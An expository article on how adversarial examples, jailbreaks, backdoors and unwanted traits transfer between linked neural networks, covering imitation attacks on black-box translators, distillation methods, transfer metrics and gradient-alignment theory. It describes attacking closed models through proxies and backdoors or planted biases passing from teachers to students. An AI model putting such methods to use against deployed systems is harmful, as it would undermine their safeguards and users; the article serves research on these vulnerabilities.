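# How Links Between Neural Networks Affect Whether Their Failures Transfer: From a Shared Task to Distillation

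## Proxy models, target models and the ways they can be linked

A weakness in one neural network sometimes also appears in another. Researchers call this transfer, and it matters most for models that outsiders cannot inspect. A company that sells access to a model usually lets customers see the model's answers but not its weights, the numbers set during training. Outsiders who want to know where that model fails have to look for failures in a different model and then check whether they transfer. Whether they do depends partly on how the two models were made.

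In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) sent about 4.5 million English sentences to Google Translate, collected the German translations and trained an imitation model on them. Because they had this model's weights, they could calculate which small edits to a sentence would make it mistranslate. One edit changed the temperature in a cry for help from 100°F to 102°F, and the imitation model's German translation gave it as 22°C, which is room temperature. In April 2020, Google Translate made the same mistake on the same edited sentence.

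In this example, Google Translate is the target model, the one whose failures someone wants to understand. The imitation is the proxy model, which they study or attack in its place (many papers use "surrogate" or "substitute"). The imitation is also a student, because it was trained on the outputs of another model, its teacher, which here is Google Translate. A proxy doesn't have to be a student. A public translation model that was never trained on Google's translations can also serve as a proxy for Google Translate, though perhaps a worse one. An attack that uses a model's weights is a white-box attack, and one that uses only the model's outputs is a black-box attack.

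### Four kinds of failure

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that is designed to make a model err but still looks like a valid input to a human. The standard example is a photograph with changes too faint to see, and the temperature sentence is a text version. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse.

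A backdoor is planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally, which makes the backdoor hard to notice. An unwanted behavioural trait is a slant, preference or bad habit that appears in the model's ordinary answers, without any trigger. A student model can acquire a trait even from data that has no visible connection to it. This is called subliminal learning.

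"Transfer" has two meanings here. With adversarial examples and jailbreaks, a researcher takes an input that worked on one model and tries it on another. With backdoors and traits, the behaviour itself passes from one model to another through training.

### Forms of coupling

Coupling is anything in the making of two models that links them. Roughly from loose to tight, the common forms are these:

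- The same task and nothing more. Wallace and colleagues also trained a translation model on a public English–German corpus that commercial services may not train on. That model and Google Translate do the same job, and neither learned from the other.
- The same training data. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of faked faces. Some pairs learned from the same face-swapped pictures although one network was convolutional and the other a Transformer, two quite different designs.
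- The same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers. Wallace and colleagues trained two Transformers on separate halves of one collection of translated talks.
- The same pretrained base. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, made 352 image classifiers by further training of publicly available base models from 21 families. Two classifiers from one base start from identical weights, but neither ever sees the other's answers.
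- Training on the target's answers. The imitation of Google Translate is one example. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, did something similar with chat models, training a Qwen model on the replies of a Llama model from a different developer.
- Training on the target's probabilities or internal features. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, trained a small Llama model to match the scores that a larger one gives to each possible next word. Feature distillation goes further inside and has the student match the teacher's internal activations.
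- Copied weights. A developer may download an open model and deploy it with little further training, or none. A proxy with unaltered weights simply is the target, and an attack on it is a white-box attack.

These links do not form a single scale on which each step down the list means more shared failures. Arakelyan and colleagues' classifiers share a base but no outputs, while the Qwen and Llama models share outputs but no base, and the definitions don't make either pair closer. Being "the same model" also combines properties that can be separated. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used some language models that share their initialisation (the weights from which training starts) but not the order of their training text, and others that share the order but not the initialisation.

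The ranking of links can also change with the attack. When Mamede and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, sharing the exact network design raised the success of transferred attacks by 22 percentage points, more than any other link. When they used an attack built to survive small rotations, shifts and noise, shared pretraining (21 points) and shared training data (19 points) had the largest effects. Both tests used the same 60 detectors, so a single measure of how closely two detectors are linked could not have predicted both results.

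Outsiders often know only some of the links between commercial models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes two models with public weights. Their tokenizer, the list of text fragments into which a model cuts its input, extends the one used in OpenAI's closed models o4-mini and GPT-4o, and their later training followed a process similar to o4-mini's. These links do not show how much data or which weights the models share.

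### How distillation works

Distillation is the coupling that experimenters can most easily create on purpose. A language model writes by giving a probability to every token (a word or fragment of one) in its vocabulary, picking one, adding it to the text and starting again. Soft-label distillation works directly on those probabilities:

1. The teacher reads a stretch of text, $c$, and gives each possible next token $a$ a probability $q(a \mid c)$.
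2. The student reads the same text and gives its own probabilities, $\pi_\theta(a \mid c)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights.
3. A loss function turns the mismatch into a number.
4. The training algorithm adjusts $\theta$ slightly to make that number smaller, and the cycle repeats at the next position and on the next text.

Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss as

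$$\ell(c) = -\sum_a q(a \mid c)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid c) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. The student cannot change it, so training can only reduce the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose the vocabulary had three tokens, the teacher gave them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gave them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The divergence would be 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.09. Training would raise the student's first probability and lower the other two.

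In hard-label distillation, the student trains on the teacher's written answers as if they were ordinary text, without seeing the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher wrote the first of the three tokens, the loss is −ln 0.4, about 0.92, and the student gets no information that the teacher gave the second token three times the probability of the third. It could recover that information only from many sampled answers to the same prompt. People still use hard labels, often because they have to. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) points out that the best teachers are often closed and that running a teacher throughout training is expensive. Hard labels also work between models with different vocabularies, where soft labels need some way to match up the tokens.

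Both methods, as described so far, train the student on text that it did not write. Once in use, the student has to continue from its own words, mistakes included. If it goes wrong halfway through a calculation, a model answer from the teacher is no guide to what should come next. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. Tang and colleagues, for instance, gave the student the first 64 tokens of a document, let it write a continuation, and had the teacher compute its probabilities at every position of what the student had written. Their main loss was the divergence taken the other way round,

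$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, q) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid c)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid c)}{q(a \mid c)}.$$

The direction of the KL divergence matters when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. The forward form, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, penalises the student for giving too little probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher. The reverse form penalises it for giving probability to outputs that are unlikely under the teacher. Song and Zheng treat the choice of divergence and the source of the text as separate decisions, and some methods mix them.

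With hard labels, a teacher's flaw can reach the student only through the text that the teacher writes. With soft labels, the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities for words that nobody wrote, so a person who reads the training text does not see everything the student learns from.

### From student to teacher, and from teacher to student

Distillation links a student model to its teacher, and researchers can test whether failures transfer in either direction. Wallace and colleagues tested transfer from student to teacher by looking for flaws in an imitation of Google Translate and checking whether Google Translate shared them. Angell and colleagues did the same with jailbreaks, but trained the student only on the teacher's replies to harmless requests. If a jailbreak then worked better on the teacher, the improvement could not have come from the student copying the teacher's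 harmful answers. Substitutes for image classifiers, trained by querying the original classifier, are also used to test transfer from student to teacher.

Most work on backdoors and traits examines transfer from teacher to student. The student is the target, and the worry is that it inherits a backdoor or trait from a teacher that the student's makers did not check. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the experimenters planted a bias in a teacher with a small amount of doctored training data. Students distilled from that teacher showed the bias in a larger share of their answers than the teacher did.

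Evidence about transfer in one direction is weak evidence about transfer in the other. A student may share many of its teacher's blind spots and still fail to pick up a backdoor whose trigger never occurred in the distillation data. Even when transfer is measured only from teacher to student, swapping the two models' roles can change the result. Tang and colleagues found pairs in which a preference passed far more strongly from model A to model B than from B to A. Models that share only a pretrained base have no teacher or student, but order can still matter. Mamede and colleagues therefore counted each pair of detectors twice, once with each as the source of the attack.

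### Measuring transfer

The transfer rate is the share of inputs that cause a failure in one model and also cause it in another. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, states it as a conditional probability. Let $F$ be the model under attack, $G$ the other model, $y$ the right answer for input $x$, and $x'$ the altered input. Then

$$T(F \to G) = P\big[\,G(x') \neq y \;\big|\; F(x) = G(x) = y,\; F(x') \neq y\,\big].$$

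The conditional rate is the share of inputs that also fool $G$, among those that both models originally got right and on which the attack fooled $F$. Some earlier work instead used the joint probability that both models are right at first and the attack then fools both. If an attack fools $F$ on 50 inputs out of 100 and 20 of those also fool $G$, the joint rate is 20% and the conditional rate is 40%. A better attack on $F$ would raise the joint rate even if the two models were no more alike.

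Published transfer rates use different denominators. Mamede and colleagues divide by every image that the target classified correctly before the attack, whether or not the attack worked on the source. Arakelyan and colleagues divide by every test image, so the target's ordinary mistakes count as successes for the attacker. A 30% rate in two studies may therefore describe quite different pairs of models.

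Even with the denominator fixed, a raw transfer rate depends on more than the link between the models. It also depends on how robust the target is and how strong the attack is. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) adjusts for the target's robustness by dividing the transfer rate by the rate at which a direct white-box attack fools the same target, so a 15% transfer rate becomes 0.5 if direct attacks succeed 30% of the time. On attack strength, Angell and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that work most reliably on one model are also the most likely to work on others.

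Two models can also agree by coincidence. Fidelity, the rate at which two models give the same output, right or wrong, is high for any two accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) notes that two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will agree on at least 81% of questions. Some questions also have a wrong answer that nearly every model is prone to give. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, account for this when comparing 38 language models in pairs. For each pair, they use the other 36 models to estimate how often two models that both err on a question would pick the same wrong answer, and count only agreement beyond that estimate.

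The most direct remedy is a control student, a model made like the student but without the link under test. Take an invented example. A researcher has 100 altered images that fool a teacher, and 40 of them also fool its student. The researcher then trains a control of the same architecture on the same images, with labels from people instead of from the teacher, and 30 of the 100 fool the control. The transfer rate to the student is 40%, but the excess transfer, the part that the link accounts for, is

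$$40\% - 30\% = 10 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The other 30 points would have been there without the link, because of the shared task, images and architecture. With only 100 images, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 13 points either way if the two counts are treated as independent samples, so the link might account for none of it. With 1,000 images and the same percentages, the margin shrinks to about 4 points. A careful study would also train several students and several controls, because two runs of the same training recipe differ by chance.

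Real controls are seldom this clean. In a laboratory version of their translation experiment, Wallace and colleagues found that 38% of attacks on an imitation also worked on its teacher. Their baseline, which they call "very rough", was the 11.5% transfer rate between two Transformers trained on separate halves of the data. Shared data may explain part of the gap, because the imitation trained on the same source sentences as its teacher, while the control pair had no sentences in common. Attacks found on the model that shared only the task with Google Translate worked against it 8.8% of the time, about half as often as those found on the imitation.

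What a comparison can show depends on what its control leaves out. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher with its student before and after distillation. This takes little extra work, but the earlier version of the student has had no extra training, so a difference could come from extra training in general. Tang and colleagues, who study a liking for a particular animal, put their control students through the same distillation with a teacher that lacks this trait, either the untouched base model or a placebo teacher trained on documents that mention no animals. For backdoors, the corresponding check is the false trigger rate, which is how often the planted behaviour appears without the trigger. In De Muri and colleagues' jailbreaking tests, students of teachers with no backdoor already gave harmful answers about 10% of the time,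 so a 12% rate with the trigger present would be weak evidence of an inherited backdoor.

Researchers studying existing models cannot go back and train a control, so Mamede and colleagues approximate one by matching. To isolate the effect of network design, they compare pairs of detectors that share a design with pairs that do not, holding the pretraining and training data of both detectors fixed, and average over all such comparisons. Averaging every pair that shares a design, without this matching, could make an effect of the data look like an effect of the design.

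## Theory: when two networks should share a weakness

Simple calculus describes both transfer through a reused input and transfer through training, as long as the changes to the input or weights are small.

### A small step along the proxy's gradient

Let $\ell_F(x)$ be the loss of the proxy $F$ on an input $x$, a number that grows as the model gives the right answer less probability, and let $\ell_G(x)$ be the loss of the target $G$ on the same input. The gradient $\nabla \ell_F(x)$ lists how fast the loss changes with each number in the input, which for a photograph means each pixel. It points in the direction in which the loss climbs fastest. An attacker who may change the input only by a small length $\varepsilon$ does best to spend all of it on a step along the proxy's gradient:

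$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla \ell_F(x)}{\|\nabla \ell_F(x)\|}.$$

The attacker then gives $x+\delta$ to the target. Over a short distance the target's loss is close to a straight line, so it changes by the inner product of the step and the target's own gradient:

$$\ell_G(x+\delta)-\ell_G(x)\;\approx\;\delta\cdot\nabla \ell_G(x)\;=\;\varepsilon\,\|\nabla \ell_G(x)\|\cos\varphi.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. The attack raises the target's loss if $\cos\varphi$ is positive. If the gradients are at right angles, the step has no first-order effect on the loss, and if the angle is wider, the step makes the target more confident in the right answer.

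Suppose the target's gradient has length 5 and the step has length 0.2. A direct attack on the target would raise its loss by 1. If the proxy's gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's, an attack built on the proxy would raise the target's loss by 0.3. A cosine of 0.3 indicates that the two networks have a good deal in common, because two random directions in the space of 28-by-28-pixel images typically have a cosine of only about 0.04, positive or negative.

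Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this formula and took two measures from it. $S$ is the length of the target's gradient, which measures how sensitive the target is to small changes. $R$ is $\cos\varphi$, which is also the ratio of the damage done by the borrowed attack to the damage done by a direct one. They added a third measure, $V$, because real attacks take many steps to climb to a peak of the proxy's loss, and that peak may be a quirk of the proxy's training examples. $V$ is the variance of the proxy's loss at $x$ across different training sets from the same source.

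Of these, only $R$ depends on the pair of models. $S$ belongs to the target alone and $V$ to the proxy's training recipe, so a link between the two can act on a one-step attack only through the angle. If a linked proxy and a control attack the same target with steps of the same length, the difference in damage is

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla \ell_G(x)\|\,\big(\cos\varphi_{\text{linked}}-\cos\varphi_{\text{control}}\big).$$

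The same difference in alignment therefore produces a larger excess when the target is fragile. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* divides by the success of a direct attack, which roughly cancels this effect.

To test the measures, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. Targets and proxies had 5,900 training images each, drawn from the same source but with no images in common. Across many pairs of classifier types, those with better-aligned gradients had a higher ratio of transferred to direct errors. Proxies with strong regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps the learned function simple, had a lower $V$ and transferred better on average, even with only a fifth of the training images. $S$ was useful only for comparing classifiers of the same type. A weakly regularised logistic classifier had the longest gradients but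 was not the most vulnerable. This makes sense because doubling every weight of a linear classifier doubles its gradient without moving the boundary between its two answers.

They also ran attacks that corrupt a model's training data instead of its inputs. Some of these harmed the target more when built on a proxy than when built on the target itself. The formula rules that out because a cosine cannot exceed 1, so the straight-line approximation must have been inaccurate for these attacks. They attribute the result to the proxy's smoother surface, which can lead the attacker's search to a better peak than the target's bumpy surface does.

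### Smoothness and the bounds on transfer

How far the approximation holds depends on how quickly the gradient turns as the input moves. *TRS* (2021), a paper on building groups of models that do not share weaknesses, defines a model as $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance between any two inputs. The approximation is then off by at most $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$, and an attack is certain to raise the target's loss if

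$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla \ell_G(x)\|\cos\varphi \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2.$$

In the numerical example above, the predicted rise was 0.3. With $\beta = 10$ the error is at most 0.2, so the true rise lies between 0.1 and 0.5. With $\beta = 100$ the error could be as large as 2, so we can't even tell from the formula whether the loss goes up or down.

*TRS* turns this into bounds on the probability that both models classify an input correctly and an attack then makes both give one particular wrong label. (A parallel pair of bounds covers attacks that accept any wrong label.) Let $\underline{S}$ be the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs and labels. The lower bound has the form

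$$\Pr[\text{transfer}]\;\ge\; C-k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}.$$

$C$ is the attack's success rate on the proxy minus both models' ordinary error rates and terms that depend on each model's loss surface. As the models become less smooth, $C$ falls and $k$ grows, so similar gradients guarantee less.

The upper bound rests on a piece of geometry. If two gradients are an angle $\varphi$ apart, no direction can be closer than $\varphi/2$ to both of them, so any perturbation has a cosine of at most $\cos(\varphi/2)=\sqrt{(1+\cos\varphi)/2}$ with at least one. Let $\overline{S}$ be the largest cosine between the gradients over all inputs and labels, $B$ a cap on the length of either gradient, $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ the models' average losses on ordinary inputs, and $\ell_{\min}$ the lowest loss that either model gives to the attacker's chosen label before the attack. Then

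$$\Pr[\text{transfer}]\;\le\;\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{(1+\overline{S})/2}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2},$$

provided that the denominator is positive, which limits the result to weak attacks.

To illustrate the formula with made-up values, suppose the average losses are 0.05 each, $\ell_{\min}=4$ and $\varepsilon B=1$. For fairly smooth models, with $\beta\varepsilon^2=0.2$, the bound rises from 4.8% when $\overline{S}$ is 0 to 5.6% when it is 1. For rougher models, with $\beta\varepsilon^2=1.5$, it rises from 13% to 20%. Two models can also share a weakness when their gradients are at right angles. A step along one gradient leaves the other model's loss unchanged, but a perturbation halfway between the gradients has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so an attacker who knows both models can raise both models' losses.

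These theorems assume that both models are accurate and $\beta$-smooth, and that the attack works on the proxy and stays within a fixed length. Networks built from ReLU units, a very common design, have gradients that jump at some points, so strictly no finite $\beta$ fits them. The similarities are also worst cases over every possible input. A single input on which the two gradients point in opposite directions lowers $\underline{S}$ to −1 and makes the lower bound useless, however well the gradients align elsewhere. The bounds are better for predicting whether a change in similarity or smoothness should increase or decrease transfer than for predicting the transfer rate.

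Training experiments support the claim that dissimilar gradients alone are not enough to prevent transfer. *TRS* compared groups of image classifiers trained for dissimilar gradients with groups trained for both dissimilar gradients and smoothness. Under a standard white-box attack on small colour photographs, the groups trained only for dissimilar gradients classified 0% of the attacked images correctly, against 50.5% for the groups trained for both. The comparison isn't clean evidence about transfer, because smoothness also protects each member of the group against direct attack.

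Making a proxy smoother can also make its gradients less similar to the target's. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied proxies that had trained on attacked images. Proxies trained on mild attacks produced more transferable attacks than ordinary proxies did, while those trained on strong attacks produced less transferable ones. As the training attacks grew stronger, the proxies became steadily smoother, but their gradients moved away from the target's. The researchers attribute this to the altered training data, and found that four common ways of modifying training data, such as blending two pictures into one, also reduced gradient similarity and transfer. This qualifies the advice from Demontis and colleagues to prefer simple, smooth proxies. It also suggests one way shared data could link two models, since a proxy trained on differently distributed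 data may lose alignment with the target even if it does the same task.

### Why a shared start pulls a student towards its teacher

The calculations so far concern gradients with respect to the input, but the transfer of flaws from teacher to student depends on how the weights affect the outputs. Cloud and colleagues, who first reported subliminal learning, proved a theorem about a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher did. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives a linearised version that takes only a few lines.

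Call the common starting weights $\theta_0$. The teacher's training changed them by $D$, so the teacher now has weights $\theta_0+D$. Put the model's outputs on all the distillation inputs into one long list $z(\theta)$, and let $J$ be the table of its derivatives at $\theta_0$, which records how fast each output changes with each weight. If $D$ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from those of the untrained student by

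$$z(\theta_0+D)-z(\theta_0)\approx JD.$$

The student trains to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. One gradient step of size $\eta$ changes its weights by

$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\,J^{\top}JD,$$

and the inner product of that change with the teacher's own change is

$$D\cdot\Delta\theta \approx \eta\,D^{\top}J^{\top}JD = \eta\,\|JD\|^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length is never negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change. This holds for any inputs, including photographs, random noise or lists of numbers. The product is zero only if $JD$ is zero, meaning that the teacher's change does not affect its outputs on those inputs to first order.

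Moving from weights to behaviour takes one more assumption. Suppose the teacher acquired a trait in a single gradient step of size $\eta_T$ on some loss $L$ that is low for models with the trait, so that $D=-\eta_T\nabla L(\theta_0)$. The student's step then changes $L$ by about

$$\nabla L\cdot\Delta\theta = -\frac{\eta}{\eta_T}\,\|JD\|^2.$$

The student has moved towards the trait without training on any examples of it. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a similar result for a classifier with two separate sets of outputs, one for the task and one for the student to imitate. The influence has to pass through the layers that the two sets share. In their test with handwritten digits, the student imitated only the outputs unrelated to the task, on random noise. It classified 75% of digits correctly if it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5%, about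 chance, if it did not.

The theorem covers only one step, but distillation takes thousands. After the first step the student has new weights and a new $J$, and nothing guarantees that the next step will still go in the right direction. Li and colleagues argue that a helpful component survives at every step and adds up while the rest averages out, but they assume the averaging. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the alignment directly in a similar digit experiment. It was positive on 78% of steps, with an average cosine of only 0.0075. When they removed the aligned part of each update, the student's accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, so this tiny bias did account for the learning. Zhang and Chen found that the effect weakens if the teacher moves too far from the common starting point, as expected when the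 linear approximation fails.

The guarantee also applies to $D$ as a whole, not to each thing the teacher learned. Take a linear model whose teacher raised both of its weights by 1, so $D=(1,1)$, and a single distillation input $(1,-0.5)$. The teacher's output on this input rises by 0.5, and the student's step is proportional to $(0.5,-0.25)$. This step has a positive inner product with $D$, but it moves the second weight the wrong way. If the teacher's flaw came from its second weight, the student has moved away from the flaw. Zhang and Chen saw how much this can matter in classifiers of both digits and clothing. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students from the same starting weights to copy only its digit outputs. Small convolutional students picked up almost none of the confusion. A narrow, fully connected network reached about 41% of the teacher's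 confusion rate, with a standard error of 16 points.

The theorem does not apply if the student and teacher start from different weights. The difference between their weights after the teacher's training then combines what the teacher learned with the arbitrary difference between their starting weights, and it is usually too large for a linear approximation. However, Tang and colleagues found that preferences can still pass between language models with different starting weights, and even between models of different architectures, whose weights cannot be meaningfully subtracted.

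### Directions that the training data do not reach

For linear classifiers the mathematics covers the whole of training, from any start. Such a classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and answers yes if the score is at least zero. Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, studied a student that learns from a linear teacher's probabilities in very small steps until its loss stops falling. With teacher weights $w_*$, student weights $w$ and training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the gradient of the student's loss is

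$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\sigma(w\cdot x_i)-\sigma(w_*\cdot x_i)\big)\,x_i,$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. This is a weighted sum of the inputs, so training can move the student's weights only in directions that the inputs span. Phuong and Lampert proved that a student that starts at zero ends at the projection of the teacher's weights onto that span. If there are at least as many inputs as features, and the inputs come from a continuous distribution, the student recovers the teacher exactly. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, extend the result to a student that starts at any weights $w_0$. It ends at

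$$\hat w = w_0 + P\,(w_*-w_0),$$

where $P$ is the projection onto the span of the inputs. In the directions that the data cover, the student takes on the teacher's weights. In all others it keeps whatever it started with.

A made-up example with two features shows how this affects shared failures. The teacher has weights $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the second feature is zero in every distillation input. Three students train on the same data from different starts. The teacher gives some inputs, such as $(1,0)$, a score of 0.6. If we move one of these inputs a distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers a student's score fastest, the teacher's score falls by $\varepsilon\cos\varphi$, because the teacher's weights have length 1. Here $\varphi$ is the angle between the student's and teacher's weights. The teacher's answer flips once the drop exceeds 0.6.

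| Student's start | Student's end | Cosine with teacher | Step length that flips the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | just over 0.6 |
| (0, 0) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | just over 1.0 |
| (0, −0.8) | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.28 | never |

Agreement on the training data does not determine whether two models share their failures. All three students give exactly the teacher's probabilities on every distillation input, and their fidelity on fresh inputs of the same kind would also be 100%. But attacks on one student work on the teacher as well as direct attacks do, while attacks on another never work on it. For the third student, a step of 0.6 from $(1,0)$ reaches the edge of an error but raises the teacher's score to about 0.77.

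A shared start would not be enough to align the third student with the teacher. If the teacher had also begun at $(0,-0.8)$ and learned from richer data, its change would be $D=(0.6, 1.6)$ and the student's would be $(0.6, 0)$. The inner product of these changes is 0.36, positive as the theorem requires, but the cosine between the finished models is still −0.28. The student that began at $(0, 0.8)$ matches the teacher because it already had the teacher's second weight. Two models made from one pretrained base are in roughly the same situation if the base supplied the weakness and later training did not change it. Adding one distillation input with a non-zero second feature would remove the difference between the students by taking all three to $(0.6, 0.8)$.

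### What to expect from experiments

If deep networks behave at all like the linear case, the variety of inputs used for distillation should matter more than their number. More inputs of the same kind would help the student imitate the teacher on that kind of input but do little to increase transfer. More varied inputs could increase transfer even after the student fully agrees with the teacher on the old ones. A shared pretrained base should matter most when later training is narrow. Its effect should fade if that training is long and varied.

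Smoothness could confound the comparison with a control. If distillation produces smoother students than ordinary labels do, attacks built on those students may work better on every target, not just their teacher. Researchers can check for this by trying the same attacks on a model with no link to the student, because better alignment with the teacher should mainly raise transfer to the teacher.

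For planted flaws, the shared-start theorem suggests that a widespread preference should pass to the student more easily than a well-hidden backdoor, which barely changes the teacher's outputs on ordinary inputs. Training on hard labels should push the student in the same direction as training on soft labels, but with more noise, because the average update over many sampled answers equals the soft-label update. But experimenters usually filter the samples to remove visible signs of the trait, and the two updates are then no longer equal.

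The cosine formula is at best an analogy for jailbreaks, because adding or replacing words is a jump rather than a short step, and success depends on a whole reply rather than a single loss. Even for images, the formula doesn't give one angle that applies to all attacks. An attack that averages the gradient over shifted copies of a picture follows a different direction from the plain gradient. This may partly explain why Mamede and colleagues found that the most important link between detectors changed with the attack.

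These results also take the angle between two gradients as given and do not explain why networks that share only a task should have aligned gradients. One proposal is that both networks learn the same non-robust features, which are predictive but fragile patterns. Only measurements on separately trained networks can show how much alignment a shared task produces, and so how high the transfer rate to an unlinked control will be.

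## Comparisons of networks trained separately

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others too, even those that had different architectures or were trained on separate sets of images, as BenShmuel recounts in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) puts the success rate in later studies at around 30–70%.

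Those rates mostly describe untargeted attacks, which count any wrong answer as a success. A targeted attack aims for one wrong label and transfers only if the other network gives that label. Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their attacks on an ordinary proxy could change each pixel by at most 4 of its 255 brightness levels. Across four target networks with other designs, 42–71% of untargeted attacks succeeded, but only 13–35% of targeted ones did. On larger photographs, the ranges were 8–18% for untargeted attacks and 1–4% for targeted ones.

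Transfer of a targeted attack is better evidence that two networks have something in common than transfer of an untargeted one. An untargeted attack may work only because the added noise makes a picture harder for any network to classify. With a thousand classes, a targeted attack is very unlikely to produce the intended label by luck. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that a targeted success suggests both networks rely on similar information and use it in the same way.

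Targeted attacks can transfer often between some networks, so the old rule that they rarely do needs qualifying. In tests with 1,000 classes, Springer and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried the results on a network called Xception. The targeted success rate was 10% when the attack used the standard training loss and 46% when it directly raised the ResNet-50's raw score for the intended label. Larger alterations also help. Zhang and colleagues' targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 54–85% of the time with alterations of 16 brightness levels. Targeted attacks still rarely transfer between more distant pairs. Even when the attack raised the raw score, only 3.9% of targeted examples transferred from the ResNet-50 to a vision Transformer (ViT), and 0.4% to CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

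### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the gradient alignment between separately trained networks to their training data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. In a task with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class. It is also non-robust if small changes $\delta$ to the inputs can reverse that tendency:

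$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big] < 0.$$

For example, a faint texture might be more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. Ordinary training optimizes only for correct answers, so a network learns to use such a pattern as readily as it uses ears and tails. If the pattern is common in the data, two networks trained on different samples will probably both learn it, and an attack that reverses it will fool both.

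To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered every CIFAR-10 training picture until an ordinary ResNet-50 put it in the next class on the list, then relabeled it as that class. Every new label looked wrong to a person, since a picture of a cat, for example, was now labeled "deer". A new network trained on these pictures still classified 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible content had been paired with the wrong class throughout training, so the network must have learned from the faint alterations. It classified only 16.2% of the test pictures as the visible content would have taught it to, such as labeling an unaltered cat "deer".

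The researchers then trained five architectures on the mislabelled pictures. The better an architecture scored on ordinary test pictures, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. The same was true of targeted attacks. This is consistent with transfer depending on learning the same fragile patterns. But it is a correlation across five architectures and one source network, and similarity to the ResNet-50's design could have raised both the test scores and the transfer rates in some other way.

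The five networks were also not trained independently of the ResNet-50. They were trained on the labels it predicted for the altered pictures, so they were its hard-label students. Eric Wallace's comment on the paper, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), suggests reading the experiment as distillation. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues largely accept this reading. They reply that students with other architectures could have copied only the teacher's features, not its weights, and that the students could not have learned to classify ordinary pictures from features that were useless on those pictures. The transfer tests used normally trained networks, so the students' dependence on the ResNet-50 did not inflate the transfer rates.

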